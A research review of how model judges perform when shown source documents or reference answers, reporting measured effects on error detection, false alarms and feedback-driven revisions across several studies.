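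## Model judges shown a source document or a reference answer

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI system what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The system looked up three passages, then replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure. A model judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An earlier score might have made the judge more suspicious, but it could not have revealed the mistake.

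Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho used seven public datasets to test how a judge's results change with the material that comes with the answer, keeping the model and instructions the same. Below, "informed" judges are those given the material the answer had to respect, such as retrieved passages, a news article or a user's instructions, and "uninformed" judges are those without it.

The team recorded its predictions before the runs, but the record is private, so outsiders can't check it. Of the 81 predictions it tested, only 32 met the standard it had set, and 50 had results in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from the team's theory failed, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

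### What the source adds

In one test, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound items passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document.

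A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its balanced accuracy without the document was only 0.587, compared with 0.795 for Gemini with it. Having the document lowered Gemini's false alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Combined with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that its catch rate rose from about 58% to 74% and its discrimination (d′) from about 0.4 to 1.7.

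Three judges are too few to show that capability never helps. A stronger model may have learned more public facts and so need the document less often. But no model can have learned a company's private invoices, so even a very capable judge would need to be shown them to check the tax calculation.

Showing judges the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English, the share of errors that judges caught fell by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian when they saw the English text. Kumar and colleagues think the English text led the judges to focus on whether the translation kept the meaning. If so, accurate evidence narrowed their search for errors.

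### A reference answer beside the source

Many developers already have a reference answer (a correct response to the same task) that they could give to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries with 632 sentences, about half of which contained an error. The references were human-written summaries of the same articles.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Errors caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
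|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The 95% follows from the other two figures in its row. Without the article, the judge objected to nearly everything. With the article, it was much better at recognising sound sentences, but adding the reference undid most of that improvement. The share of the judge's complaints that were right rose from 54% to 74% with the article, then fell to 58% when it also had the reference, losing 82% of the gain. Adding the reference also lowered d′ from about 1.5 to 1.0.

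The reference summary was correct, but it was only one of many acceptable summaries. If an article mentions a factory's closure and the factory's age, a good summary may include the age even if the reference leaves it out. A judge that compares the two summaries can then mistake the age for an unsupported claim, even though it appears in the article.

It is less clear why the judge kept making this mistake when it was given the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but they did not test this. Two repeat runs of the conditions that included a reference gave almost the same results. However, all the figures come from one judge and one dataset, and a small language model matched the judge's criticisms to the sentences they referred to.

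A reference answer helped when each question had a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with the relevant source text, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Adding the reference to the source text raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the source text (88% compared with 85%).

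A judge may also reject a correct answer because it differs from one the judge remembers. On the same questions, the uninformed judge rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Seeing the question may have prompted the judge to recall its own answer. The two prompts were also worded differently, which could account for some of the gap.

References can help on open-ended tasks too, at least when the judge chooses between two responses. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 judges references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them. The judges agreed with people's choices 72.3% of the time with a simple prompt and 74.0% with a reference added but little guidance on using it. Agreement rose to 79.1% when the prompt explained how to use the reference. A similarly detailed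 prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so the reference accounted for most of the gain. The benefit was smaller for summaries, where agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

These results are compatible with the harm on news summaries. A judge that objects to every departure from the reference may mark down both responses in a pair and still choose the better one, but when it looks for errors in a single summary, each objection can become a false alarm. The 11 judges were also trying to match people's preferences rather than find factual errors. The gain was largest for weak judges, while the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B, barely improved (from 85.6% to 85.9%).

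### References that contain errors

A reference helps most when the judge cannot answer the question on its own. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had judges assess answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with people about which of two answers was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

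| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers raised agreement only when they were right. When they were wrong, agreement was lower than with no reference, though that difference could be due to chance. The overall figures (0.47 without a reference and 0.64 with GPT-4o's own answer) don't show this because GPT-4o could answer most of the questions.

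Krumdick and colleagues also edited correct references to introduce a mistake that changed the final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when judges saw a correct human reference, 0.46 when they saw none and 0.21 when they saw the altered one. An unrelated reference did not lower agreement (0.50). The altered references mainly led judges to reject correct answers.

Such errors also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. However, GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that the answers were correct.

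Judges do not always follow a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by whatever reference they received. On science questions, GPT-4o graded correctly under this instruction 98.5% of the time with the original references, but 49.8% of the time when a random answer of the same type replaced them. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference. With plausible wrong references, its accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

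Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a failure, but a developer looking for real errors would want the judge to ignore a wrong reference. The two studies suggest that judges resist a reference when it plainly contradicts something they know, but are more easily misled by a subtle mistake. People who prepare references are presumably also most likely to overlook subtle mistakes.

GPT-5 followed the replaced science references almost as well as the originals (95.3% compared with 97.6%). That makes it more useful when the reference is newer than the model's knowledge, but also more vulnerable to errors in the reference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reliably make it follow the reference. On science questions, reasoning widened the drop in accuracy from 49 to 66 points with random replacements but narrowed it from 22 to 18 points with plausible ones.

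An incomplete record can mislead a judge even when everything in it is true. In Shah and colleagues' test with outdated technical standards, judges still missed errors when the record listed a standard only as having "no replacement recorded", rather than as in force. They raised no complaint about most of the answers they wrongly passed. In a later run, the researchers let judges report conflicts between the record and the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 outdated standards, while the other judges rarely or never did. So a judge may notice a conflict but not report it because the reply format has no place for it.

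### Irrelevant documents and selected passages

Kumar and colleagues also gave a judge the wrong source, a text of similar length that belonged to another answer on the same kind of task. The judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. It also caught more errors, up from 61% to 76%, because some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors. With the right source, it caught 92% of the errors and made about 7.5 false complaints per sound answer.

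Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the judge also had the right one. Adding two, five or ten of them lowered the catch rate from 92% to 90%, 89% and 87%, respectively. A retrieval system that returns too many documents may therefore be safer than one that misses the relevant document.

The judge also caught almost as many errors when it saw only a small part of the source. In another test, on 166 answers, the researchers gave it the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge caught 90.8% of errors with these sentences and 92.7% with the whole source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 per sound answer with the whole source to 3.73 with the selected sentences, and the test did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

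When the judge saw everything except those sentences, it still caught 87% of errors, but its false complaints nearly tripled. So the selected sentences helped most in recognising which claims were sound. Selecting sentences this way may work less well for finding omissions, since it starts from what the answer says, but the test did not measure this.

Selecting sentences by their closeness to the claim also avoids a weakness of the evidence in the fact-checking experiments, where people relied on quotations chosen by an AI that had already reached a verdict. But a program can still select the wrong sentences, and the judge can't tell what the program left out.

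Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint worked better than shortening the source. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, and the share of errors caught barely changed. Having the judge restate the source before its verdict did not help, and on long summaries its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

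### Acting on an uninformed judge's complaints

False complaints do more damage when a system revises its work in response to them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses and then revised them after feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran a similar test on factual questions and arithmetic problems, with Llama-3.1-8B as the writer.

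| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After an uninformed judge's complaints | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's complaints | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a perfect report from a checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. When the models received only an instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else. In a subset of 300 responses that went through more rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

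The judge in this test had unusually little information, because it saw neither the requirements nor the user's request. In a later test on the 300 responses, it saw the request but not the requirements about format, length and wording, much as a real judge might not see a developer's hidden instructions. Its complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

The other two tasks provide weaker evidence against uninformed judges. On factual questions, the judges' complaints did no clear harm beyond that of an instruction to revise. In arithmetic, an instruction to revise with no complaint attached was by far the most harmful, and the models broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work by rereading a task's instructions, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it may change a correct answer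 merely because someone asked for a revision.

Seeing the source did not guarantee useful complaints either. On the 300 responses, the informed Gemini judge complained about 52% of the requirements the models had already met, and its feedback improved the results no more than an instruction to revise did. Informed complaints from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the results by about 7 percentage points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on arithmetic, while its uninformed complaints lowered all three. The choice of judge therefore mattered more for revision than for checking claims, but only when the judge could see the source.
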